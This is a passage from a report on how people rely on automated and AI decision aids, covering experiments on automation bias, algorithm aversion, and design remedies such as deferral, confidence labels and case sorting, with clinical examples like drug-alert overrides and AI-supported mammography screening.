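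Even so, the aid improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. The abstract of the 1999 article leads with the finding that unaided participants did better, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. At these rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed at about 20 events in 100. That calculation counts all events equally, although missing one engine fire would be worse than missing a great many map points.

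People sometimes follow a wrong instruction even when an accurate gauge is on the same screen. To test whether they discount the gauge, Skitka asked 70 other students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they favoured neither source, and they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. A similar story about a car gave the same average result.

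Skitka concludes that people make commission errors because they don't check the other sources, rather than because they check and then believe the computer. The evidence for this is indirect, because the students read stories that gave both readings and their reliability, and they had no joystick to operate and no time limit. People can evidently weigh a computer against a gauge when they have nothing else to do, but they may still do it badly while flying.

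### Attention that goes elsewhere

Researchers often call insufficient checking *complacency*. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the one that software is handling. A nurse with six patients who looks at a monitor less often because software is tracking it is probably spending the time on other tasks rather than idling. The review finds complacency in experts as well as novices, and finds that simple practice does not eliminate it.

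Skitka's flight experiment fits this account only in part. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better, as they should have if it had freed their attention, and they did not find the work easier. Exaggerated confidence in the aid does not explain their errors either, since on average they thought it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Their feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map was a better predictor. Students who felt this more strongly made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. In a later experiment by Skitka, two people sharing the job made as many errors as one person alone, which may also be because each left the checking to someone else.

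### False alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes *compliance*, acting on an alert, from *reliance*, holding back while there is no alert. Because this report uses "reliance" more broadly elsewhere, the terms here will be response to alerts and confidence in silence. In principle, response to alerts should depend on the positive predictive value, and confidence in silence on the *negative predictive value*, the chance that nothing is wrong when no alert appears. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, its owner can reasonably doubt the alarm and still trust that there is no fire when it is quiet.

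Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people keep the two apart. They had 32 students steer with a joystick while watching for failures on a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A quarter of the students had no aid. The others had an aid that was perfect, gave many false alarms or missed many failures, and they knew which type of error to expect. Each student completed 80 trials, half of them with a failure:

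| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Correct silences | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Time to respond to a correct alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Correct alerts followed | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Correct silences accepted | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Wrong advice accepted | none given | 35% of false alerts | 5% of missed failures |

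As the theory predicts, misses made users less confident that no alert meant no problem, but did not change how they responded to alerts. False alarms produced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond late to a true alert or ignore it. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, compared with 0.91 seconds for students who had no aid.

False alarms also seem to have made students trust the aid less when it was silent, even though that aid never missed a failure. The share of silences they accepted hardly changed, but they steered worse. In the seconds before any alert or failure, their average steering error was 243, compared with no more than 131 for students with a perfect aid or none, probably because they were glancing at the gauge when they had no need to. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where participants looked during simulated drone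 flights in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, and found that false alarms drew their attention to the raw readings in the same way. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that they lower people's opinion of the whole system. Each group had only about eight students, so these results are rough, and the difference in steering error between the two faulty aids (243 against 182) could be chance.

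In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler made false alarms and misses equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and afterwards they learned the right answer. Raising the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% made no significant difference to how people responded to red ones. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, people stopped using the green cues, which were right 90% of the time. Since everyone saw every error, this difference can't be explained only by some errors being easier to notice. Perhaps people fear misses more than false alarms, so when they lose trust in a system, they first become unwilling to believe it when it reports no threat.

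All four groups in that experiment also did worse than they would have by always pressing the button that matched the cue. They gave too little weight to good advice, in a laboratory task fairly similar to the one in which Skitka's students relied too heavily on bad advice.

### Rare failures

How often the software failed may explain part of the difference. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6 events in 100, and students caught 59% of the events it missed. Dixon and colleagues' aid missed 32 of 40 failures, and students caught 95% of those. Students also obeyed a smaller share of wrong instructions when wrong instructions were more common. They obeyed about 65% in Skitka's study, where roughly 6% of instructions were wrong, and 35% of false alerts in Dixon and colleagues' study, where 44% of alerts were false. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. But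 people who search images without any software also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

When users catch a smaller share of errors in more reliable software, an organisation gains less by improving the software and keeping a person to check it. Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 10% of cases and its user catches 95% of the errors. In 1,000 cases, five errors get through. If a better version is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the user now catches 59% of the errors, about four get through. The software makes a tenth as many errors, but almost as many get past the user. A user whose system fails once in 10,000 cases may never have seen it fail, and may not know what a failure looks like.

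### Losing confidence after an error

People also reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that one reason is seeing software make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used real business students' applications to predict how well those students had done. They could also use a statistical model built from the records of past students.

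Some participants first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw their own prediction, the model's prediction and the true result. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or neither. Everyone then chose either their own predictions or the model's to determine their pay for all of the next ten cases. They earned a dollar for each of the chosen predictions that was within five percentiles of the true result.

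In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with more than 2,300 participants in total, a model was more accurate than people. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route may think little of it, but may stop using satellite navigation that picks the same route. Someone who expected a nearly perfect model should think less of it after seeing 15 imperfect predictions, but it is a mistake to judge the model against perfection and oneself more leniently.

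### Why other experiments find a preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people can rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, advised them that it was 163 pounds (the truth was 164), and let them revise the guess. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, but 30% when it was presented as the average guess of other people. The preference for algorithmic advice also appeared in predictions of song charts and romantic attraction. Researchers asked to forecast one of these results expected people to prefer human advice.

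Differences in what people had seen and what they were choosing between explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also chose the model more often than the human when they had seen neither perform. They turned against the model after seeing it make errors, whereas the people guessing weights had seen none. The alternative in the weight experiment was advice from strangers, which people routinely undervalue. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Much apparent distrust of software may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment.

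People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. The advice in the weight experiment was the average of 415 earlier guesses, which is usually much closer to the truth than a single guess. By the formula for combining independent estimates, people should have given it a weight well above 0.5, so even those who "appreciated" the algorithm under-used it. Professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

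People may say they have lost trust in a system and still rely on it as before. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced software errors. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly, reliance fell even less, and people continued to over-rely on the software. This is only one experiment, but it is another reason not to infer reliance from questionnaires. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, describe a concern in recent experiments that people follow AI advice without analysing it. They also criticise this research for neglecting realistic decisions.

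Effort probably explains some of what remains. Dietvorst's participants had to make their own ten predictions whichever option they chose, so rejecting the model took no extra work. In most jobs the system gives a finished answer, and a user who rejects it has to work out another one. The same person could easily be averse to an algorithm in the experiment and over-rely on it at work.

### Pressures at work

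The busier participants in Daly's simulated command post accepted more recommendations even though they did not trust the system more, probably because rejecting advice takes time. Tiredness probably has a similar effect, because it makes a careful check feel harder while accepting the advice stays easy.

Time pressure can also cause errors unrelated to whether users believe the software. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Readers feel obliged to work out why each mark is there, including the many false ones, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A correct mark may also lose its value when surrounded by obviously false ones. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software increased some readers' errors on some cases, and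 that this could happen even when readers said they distrusted it. Telling such readers to trust the software less would not recover the time they spend on false marks.

Blame can lead people to follow advice they believe is wrong. Suppose a nurse expects five times as much blame for a mistake if she overrides the software as she would if she followed it. If she wanted only to minimise blame, she would override it when she was more than 83% sure it was wrong. If both mistakes are equally bad for the patient, she should override it whenever she is more than 50% sure. When her confidence is between those two figures, she protects herself at the patient's expense, even though she has judged the case correctly. Her employer could change her behaviour more easily by changing how it investigates mistakes than by warning her about automation bias.

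Fear of blame can lead users to reject good advice too. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor who worries about looking incompetent may ignore software that would have helped. Whether users are more afraid of being blamed for using the software or for ignoring it presumably depends on whether colleagues and managers treat it as normal practice.

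### When an error is evidence of bias

Checking advice takes effort, and a sensible person checks a reliable source less often than an unreliable one. Economists use the term *rational inattention* for deliberately ignoring information that isn't worth the effort of obtaining. The word "bias" implies a mistake in judgment, so it may not fit a user who trusted a usually reliable system and was unlucky.

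Suppose a loan officer can phone an applicant's employer, which takes $20 worth of her time and always reveals whether the software's recommendation is wrong. A wrong recommendation that she misses costs the lender $10,000. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, each call prevents $100 of losses on average, so she should always phone. If the software improves until one in 1,000 is wrong, each call prevents only $10 of losses, and she should stop phoning. Over 1,000 applications, the lender's costs then fall from $20,000 for calls to $10,000 for one bad loan, while the share of errors the officer catches falls from 100% to zero. An investigator who saw only the bad loan, and that the officer hadn't phoned, would probably diagnose automation bias.

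Alberdi and colleagues describe a similar case in breast screening, which they call normative reliance. If the software marks most cancers, the absence of a mark is evidence that an area is healthy. A reader therefore has some reason to search unmarked areas less, or to require stronger signs of cancer there before recalling a patient. She may also have to do so, because a screening programme can recall only a limited number of women. She will then miss a few cancers that she would have found alone, even if she misses fewer in total. Relying on the software in this way can move risk from some patients to others, so a hospital has reason to examine the practice even if no reader is biased.

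Ignoring contrary information would show bias if the information was visible and easy to check, and the possible harm was large enough to justify checking. The wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment nearly meet these conditions. The students knew that the gauges and map were always right, and a glance at them on the same screen would often have exposed the error. The unannounced events are weaker evidence, because catching them meant scanning every instrument all the time. But the unaided students managed to do this, and steered about as well as those with the aid.

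The study's weak point is that the students had little at stake. They took part for course credit, and a mistake in a simulated aircraft had almost no consequences for them, so skipping even a glance might have been reasonable. Alberdi and colleagues note that an earlier study found both types of error among pilots in a simulated flight, which makes indifference a less likely explanation, although those pilots were in no danger either.

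A better experiment would vary the stakes and the failure rate. People who sensibly limit their checking should check more when either rises, whereas people who have stopped checking altogether will not. Recording eye movements would help to separate those who never looked from those who looked and discounted what they saw. An investigator of a real accident can ask what was on the screen, how long a check would have taken, and what the user had reason to believe about the system's failure rate. The investigator also needs the cases in which the same user followed the same kind of advice and it was right, because without them a sound policy can't be distinguished from a careless habit.

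Demonstrating algorithm aversion likewise requires a user who has seen both her own track record and the software's, has no information that the software lacks, and still prefers her own less accurate answer. Dietvorst's participants who bet money on themselves after watching the model outperform them nearly meet that standard. Their mistake is clearer than most of the errors that investigators blame on automation bias.

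## Arranging the work so that users can judge the advice

The organisation that runs the system can give users more time and a better way to recognise wrong advice, which telling them to be more careful does not do. It can do this because it chooses which cases users decide, what they see before deciding and how they learn to use the system.

### Advice on every case

Usually the system advises on every case and the user always makes the decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations. The analysis measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, the combinations did slightly worse than the person or the AI alone,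 whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The advice therefore helped, but people could have gained more from it.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies found both patterns with software that was right 73% of the time. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, still below the software's 73%. Since each review required a yes-or-no answer, people must have been wrong more than half the time when they overrode the software.

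Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow advice about it. If so, giving experts advice on every case would work well when the software is no better than they are, and less well as the software improves. But results varied so much between experiments that the average effect of −0.23 is a poor guide to what would happen at any one hospital or bank. Each institution can compare how well its staff alone, the software alone and both together perform.

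In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis gave such feedback. When people saw explanations without feedback, *g* was −0.31 (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it was 0.30, but that estimate rests on 24 results and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have used tasks that are easier to learn. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that feedback turns a loss into a gain, but it is a good reason to test feedback in a randomised experiment.

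### Sorting easy cases from hard ones

Another option is to let the software decide the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with about 2,000 people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The software was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities. Each participant worked under five arrangements:

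| Arrangement | Right answers | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide, with the AI's probability on every statement | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide, with one of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 s |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 74.9% | 20 s |

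The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. In the last arrangement, people received only statements to which the AI gave a probability between 33% and 69%. They were useful on these, since they were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it. Sorting the statements this way therefore raised accuracy and more than halved people's work. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

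The danger of sorting cases this way is that nobody checks the ones where the software is confident and wrong. Its safety depends on how well the software's confidence matches its accuracy, and that match may not hold at a new site or after the data change. Rare, severe errors are especially hard to rule out. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on such errors in three collections of medical images. The data supported a limit of 5% in two collections but did not support a limit of 1% in any. To show with 95% confidence that software makes a severe error in fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, evaluators need to test it on about 300 such cases and find no severe errors. A hospital that sees 50 dangerous cases a year would need six years to collect that many.

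Sorting therefore suits frequent, reversible decisions whose outcomes soon become known, such as checks on small card payments. Even then, staff should review a random sample of the cases the software decided. They can also choose in advance which kinds of case to automate. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studied this approach in content moderation. A lender might automate small renewals but send every self-employed applicant to an officer, whatever the software's confidence.

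### The system as second reader

Software can also check decisions people have already made. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the user answers all of them alone, and the system then flags the 250 answers it disagrees with. If she judges those as well as her information allows, she ends up with 890 right answers, the same number as when she sees advice on every case. But the advice can't influence her first judgment, and she doesn't have to review the other 750 cases.

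This arrangement suits work in which a missed problem could do serious harm and the user has time to examine every case properly, since it saves no reading time. It can't catch the 50 cases in which user and system make the same mistake. It also fails if users read less carefully because they expect the software to catch their slips. Skitka found that two people sharing a job made no fewer errors than one person working alone, and pairing a person with software might not reduce errors either. The next section covers trials of related arrangements in breast screening.

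### Software that withholds advice when unsure

With *deferral*, the user decides every case, but the software gives no advice on those it is likely to get wrong. Developers usually test deferral in simulations, which assume that users who get no advice decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician decided how to treat nine patients from written descriptions. All the patients were short of breath, and each could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none.

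The clinicians treated the first three patients without software. For the other six, half of the clinicians saw all of the software's predictions. The other half saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones. These are the results for the diagnoses that the software would have withheld:

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Treated without the condition | Untreated with the condition |
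|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong advice | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses that the software did show may have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may harm patients more than overtreatment.

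The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would let some errors through. Deferral suits systems that can identify the cases they are likely to get wrong, and withholding all advice on a case is probably safer than withholding part of it. An earlier conservation study did this, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong advice.

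### When one party should work alone

Combining user and system helps only if each has information the other lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that when both draw on the same information and the user doesn't allow for the overlap, she counts the shared evidence twice, as software does with copied notes. If the overlap is large, assistance is never the best arrangement, and whichever is better, the person or the AI, should do the work alone. A loan officer who reads only the file that the software used is close to this situation, but one who has also interviewed the applicant is not.

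*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used chest X-ray assessments by 159 radiologists to choose, case by case, between the AI alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the AI's advice. Even when the radiologists' time was treated as free, choosing case by case scored only 0.025 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using the best single arrangement for every case. As the cost of their time rose, the best policy became using the AI alone.

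Estimates for a better model support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues projected results for their fact-checking task using GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. The AI alone is right 86.4% of the time. People given its advice on every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best division of cases would reach 86.7%, with people deciding 14% of the statements. The projection assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. If they learned to trust the better model more, advice on every case would produce better results than 83.0%, but people would still add little.

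Software that does the work alone needs continued testing against outcomes, because this arrangement fails when conditions change and nobody notices. People are right to work without the software when local tests show that it performs poorly and its advice doesn't help, as with the Leeds program in Scotland.

### Own judgment first, and forced pauses

Where users do receive advice, designers can make it harder to accept without thinking. *Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision, for instance by asking users to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments where each decision stood alone, this reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three forms of forcing failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed especially with participants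 who did not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need such help most.

According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones that users found frustrating or cumbersome. They can also take up time. A ten-second pause on each of 200 alerts adds 33 minutes to a shift. If staff then hurry the remaining checks, the pause may do more harm than good.

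Pausing only when users are likely to go wrong would save time. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people worked through 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

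In one experiment, lay people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. They accepted wrong advice less often and made more accurate decisions. When trust was below 5, the software displayed a message that the AI was "thinking" and showed the advice ten seconds later. This did not help, presumably because people who doubt good advice need a reason to believe it more than they need time to think.

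### Explanations and counter-arguments

Explanations can supply such a reason even when the advice is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations on average. In five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also summarises, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If an explanation points to one unpaid loan, a loan officer can check that entry in a minute, but a doctor given a fluent paragraph about why a patient has pneumonia still has to read the whole X-ray.

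Srinivasan and Thomason tested software that adjusted its explanations to the user's trust. When trust was below 5, the software added a few sentences supporting its answer. Under-reliance fell by 13–31% in these cases, and final decisions became 10–19% more accurate. When trust was above 8, the software instead gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, and accuracy rose by 8–20%. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so any increase in good advice rejected was smaller than the drop in bad advice accepted.

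Showing the same texts all the time worked less well. Doctors made less accurate diagnoses when they always saw supporting explanations, and lay people with an overconfident AI did worse when they always saw counter-arguments than when they saw no explanation. In a further test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, matching the text to the user's level of trust raised accuracy from 58% to 68% when trust was low or high and the user and model disagreed.

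These groups had only 20 or 30 people each. Users who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the delay may explain part of the effect. The method is hard to apply at work, where users don't rate their trust after every case. The researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of each session, and none could reliably detect when trust was high or low. A hospital could ask users for a rating now and then, but would have to adjust the advice based on an old rating.

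### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is quicker to read than an explanation and can show users which advice to doubt, but it helps only if it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw simulated advice labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles.

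Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label fitted the advice (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), and by 2 points on puzzles where the label was reversed. People whose first answer was wrong mostly adopted right advice when it was labelled high-confidence, but mostly rejected it when it was labelled low-confidence. People whose first answer was right were more likely to give it up for wrong advice if that advice was labelled high-confidence.

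These results are the extremes. An ordinary calibrated system is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high and often right when its confidence is low, so its labels should help by less than 20 points. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may have affected the gap. Still, the result suggests why Vaccaro and colleagues found no average benefit from showing confidence. Good figures may have helped people in some experiments, and bad ones may have misled them in others.

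Users also have to compare the system's confidence with their own chance of being right. In a pilot study, people solved about 26% of the puzzles alone. Advice with a 40% chance of being right would be labelled "low" confidence, but it would still be more likely to be right than their own answer. A display could also show how often users are right in similar cases, if the organisation has measured it.

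Confidence figures don't need to be precise. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, three confidence levels worked as well as exact percentages. The next section describes a trial of traffic-light signals with physicians.

### Sets of possible answers

Software can list every answer that remains plausible instead of giving one answer with a confidence figure. The usual method is *conformal prediction*. An evaluator takes past cases with known outcomes and notes the probability the system gave to the right answer in each. Suppose this was at least 0.08 in 95% of them. In new cases, the system then lists every answer with a probability of 0.08 or more. If a patient's possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the system lists the first two. If one diagnosis has a probability of 0.95, the system lists only that one.

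If new cases resemble the old ones, about 95% of the lists will contain the right answer. A higher target makes the lists longer (*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, 2025). Length is useful to users because a long list means the prediction is uncertain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested this with 450 people on three tasks. People made more accurate decisions with lists that varied in length than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were fastest with the variable lists on two of the tasks and without any list on the third.

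Lists can also include the right answer when the system's first choice is wrong. In tests of cancer classification, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the list contained the right answer in 79.7% of such cases. But the doctor may be left with three possible subtypes and have to order another test to choose between them.

The 95% figure is reliable only with enough past cases. With only 100, the true share of lists that contain the right answer could easily be from 90% to 98%. With 1,000, it would probably be between 94% and 96%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the standard theory can give clinicians the false impression that the number of cases doesn't matter. The 95% is also an average over all patients, so the lists could omit a rare disease for almost every patient who has it.

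Designers must then decide whether users may choose an answer that isn't on the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites a large experiment in which they could. It was more common for people to answer wrongly when the list contained the right answer than to find a right answer that the list lacked. This favours restricting users to the list, but less than it seems to, because some people would have picked a wrong answer from the list anyway. The restriction would also stop a doctor from acting on something absent from the software's data. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) suggests setting the length of the lists to make the experts' decisions as accurate as possible, instead of fixing a target such as 95% beforehand.

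### Training, practice and feedback

Users can learn when a system is likely to fail only if they find out about its failures. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people made a series of judgments with AI recommendations but got no feedback, and as a group they showed no sign of learning. In Berger and colleagues' case-by-case data from three studies with feedback, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely only when they had useful signals to learn from.

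Learning which advice to doubt takes longer than learning how good a system is overall. In the example of 1,000 questions, unclear disagreements make up one case in ten, and the system is right in only 30% of them. A user would meet about three in a typical 30-case experiment. After 100 cases she would have met ten, and there would still be a 15% chance that the system had been right in at least half of them.

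Practice with known failures can help users learn to judge the advice faster. A trainer can collect past cases in which the system was wrong because of an old test result or a mismatched record, and mix them with similar cases in which it was right. Trainees decide each case, then see the answer and the cause of any error. They should also be told how often the system is wrong in real work, since the practice set exaggerates it. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a control task. The experiment supports the general idea but did not test this kind of practice in a hospital or a bank.

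Experience with real systems may help too. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, when the software deferred, the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before regained all the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher than without software, compared with 13 points for the others. But the experienced group included more physicians and more older people, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

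Training has to address the mistake that users actually make. The participants in the fact-checking experiment saw the correct answer after every statement, and still followed the AI too little. Their main problem was overconfidence. Statements they called certainly false were true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their view of the AI would have added only 0.1. An earlier study found the reverse in radiologists, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Feedback may therefore need to show amateurs their own scores and professionals the system's scores.

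Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that teaching people to reason with such probabilities is hard. He suggested that developers could instead train AI to focus on information that users aren't already looking at, which would also reduce double counting.

Practice cases with known answers may be the only quick feedback staff get in fields such as lending, where they learn outcomes late or not at all.

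### Choosing a remedy after an audit

An audit that separates reliance loss from discrimination loss can show whether users follow the system too often, too seldom or in the wrong cases. Lack of time has different signs, such as users agreeing with the system more often when their workload rises. The table gives the best-supported remedy for each fault.

| Fault | Remedy | Best evidence | Price or risk |
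|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow the system too often | Pauses or counter-arguments when trust is high | Srinivasan and Thomason: counter-arguments cut over-reliance by 10–23%, in small groups | Extra time, and someone has to ask users about their trust |
| Users follow it too seldom | Let the system decide cases in which it is confident and well calibrated | Agarwal and colleagues: accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.9% | Nobody sees the confident errors without spot checks |
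| Users follow it in the wrong cases | Confidence labels checked against local outcomes, with feedback on results | Fregosi and colleagues: accuracy rose by 20 points with ideal labels and 2 with misleading ones. The evidence for feedback is weaker | Users reject right advice that has a low label |
| Users have too little time | Send them only the uncertain cases | Agarwal and colleagues: average time per statement fell from 45 to 20 seconds | The remaining cases are harder, and the confident errors still need spot checks |

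## Clinical advice

In 2026, a hospital doctor may get advice from several systems in one shift. Prescribing software warns about drug interactions, allergies and doses, mostly by applying fixed rules. Other software, such as the Epic sepsis model, runs in the background and calculates a deterioration score from each patient's record. Radiology software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and similar software outlines possible polyps on the live video during a colonoscopy. Doctors also ask language models questions, in an ordinary chat window or through a tool built into the patient record.

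It is hard to say how many doctors act on such advice. Quartz's *Microsoft says its new AI is way better than doctors* cites American Medical Association figures from 2025 showing that 72% of employed physicians and 64% of those in private practice used AI. But these figures cover AI in general, probably including software that only writes up notes.

### What override rates show

Override logs are the simplest record of how clinicians treat alerts. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Such figures can't establish that the alerts are useless or that doctors ignore warnings, though people often cite them as proof of one or the other.

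An override rate, like a switching rate, doesn't show whether users chose the right cases. A doctor who overrides only alerts that are safe to ignore can have the same rate as one who overrides at random. The log may also record an override when the alert changed the doctor's decision, for example when a doctor responds to a drug-interaction warning by keeping both drugs but ordering an extra blood test.

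Finding out whether an override was appropriate requires reading the case. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji and colleagues, 2014) reports such a review. Clinicians overrode about 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of those overrides appropriate, but that share varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers agreed with 92% of overrides of allergy warnings, but with only 12% of overrides of warnings about drugs and doses for patients with poor kidney function.

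A hospital with results like these should treat the two types of warning differently. It could remove many of the allergy warnings, since most of them interrupt staff needlessly, and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss. A target for the overall override rate would not help, because a hospital could meet it by pressing staff to accept allergy warnings that they were right to reject.

### Breast screening with AI

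The strongest evidence that advice can improve clinical work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so the trial tested sorting and advice together.

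Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
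| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The specificity is reassuring about how much they relied on the software, because it means its false marks did not lead them to recall more healthy women.

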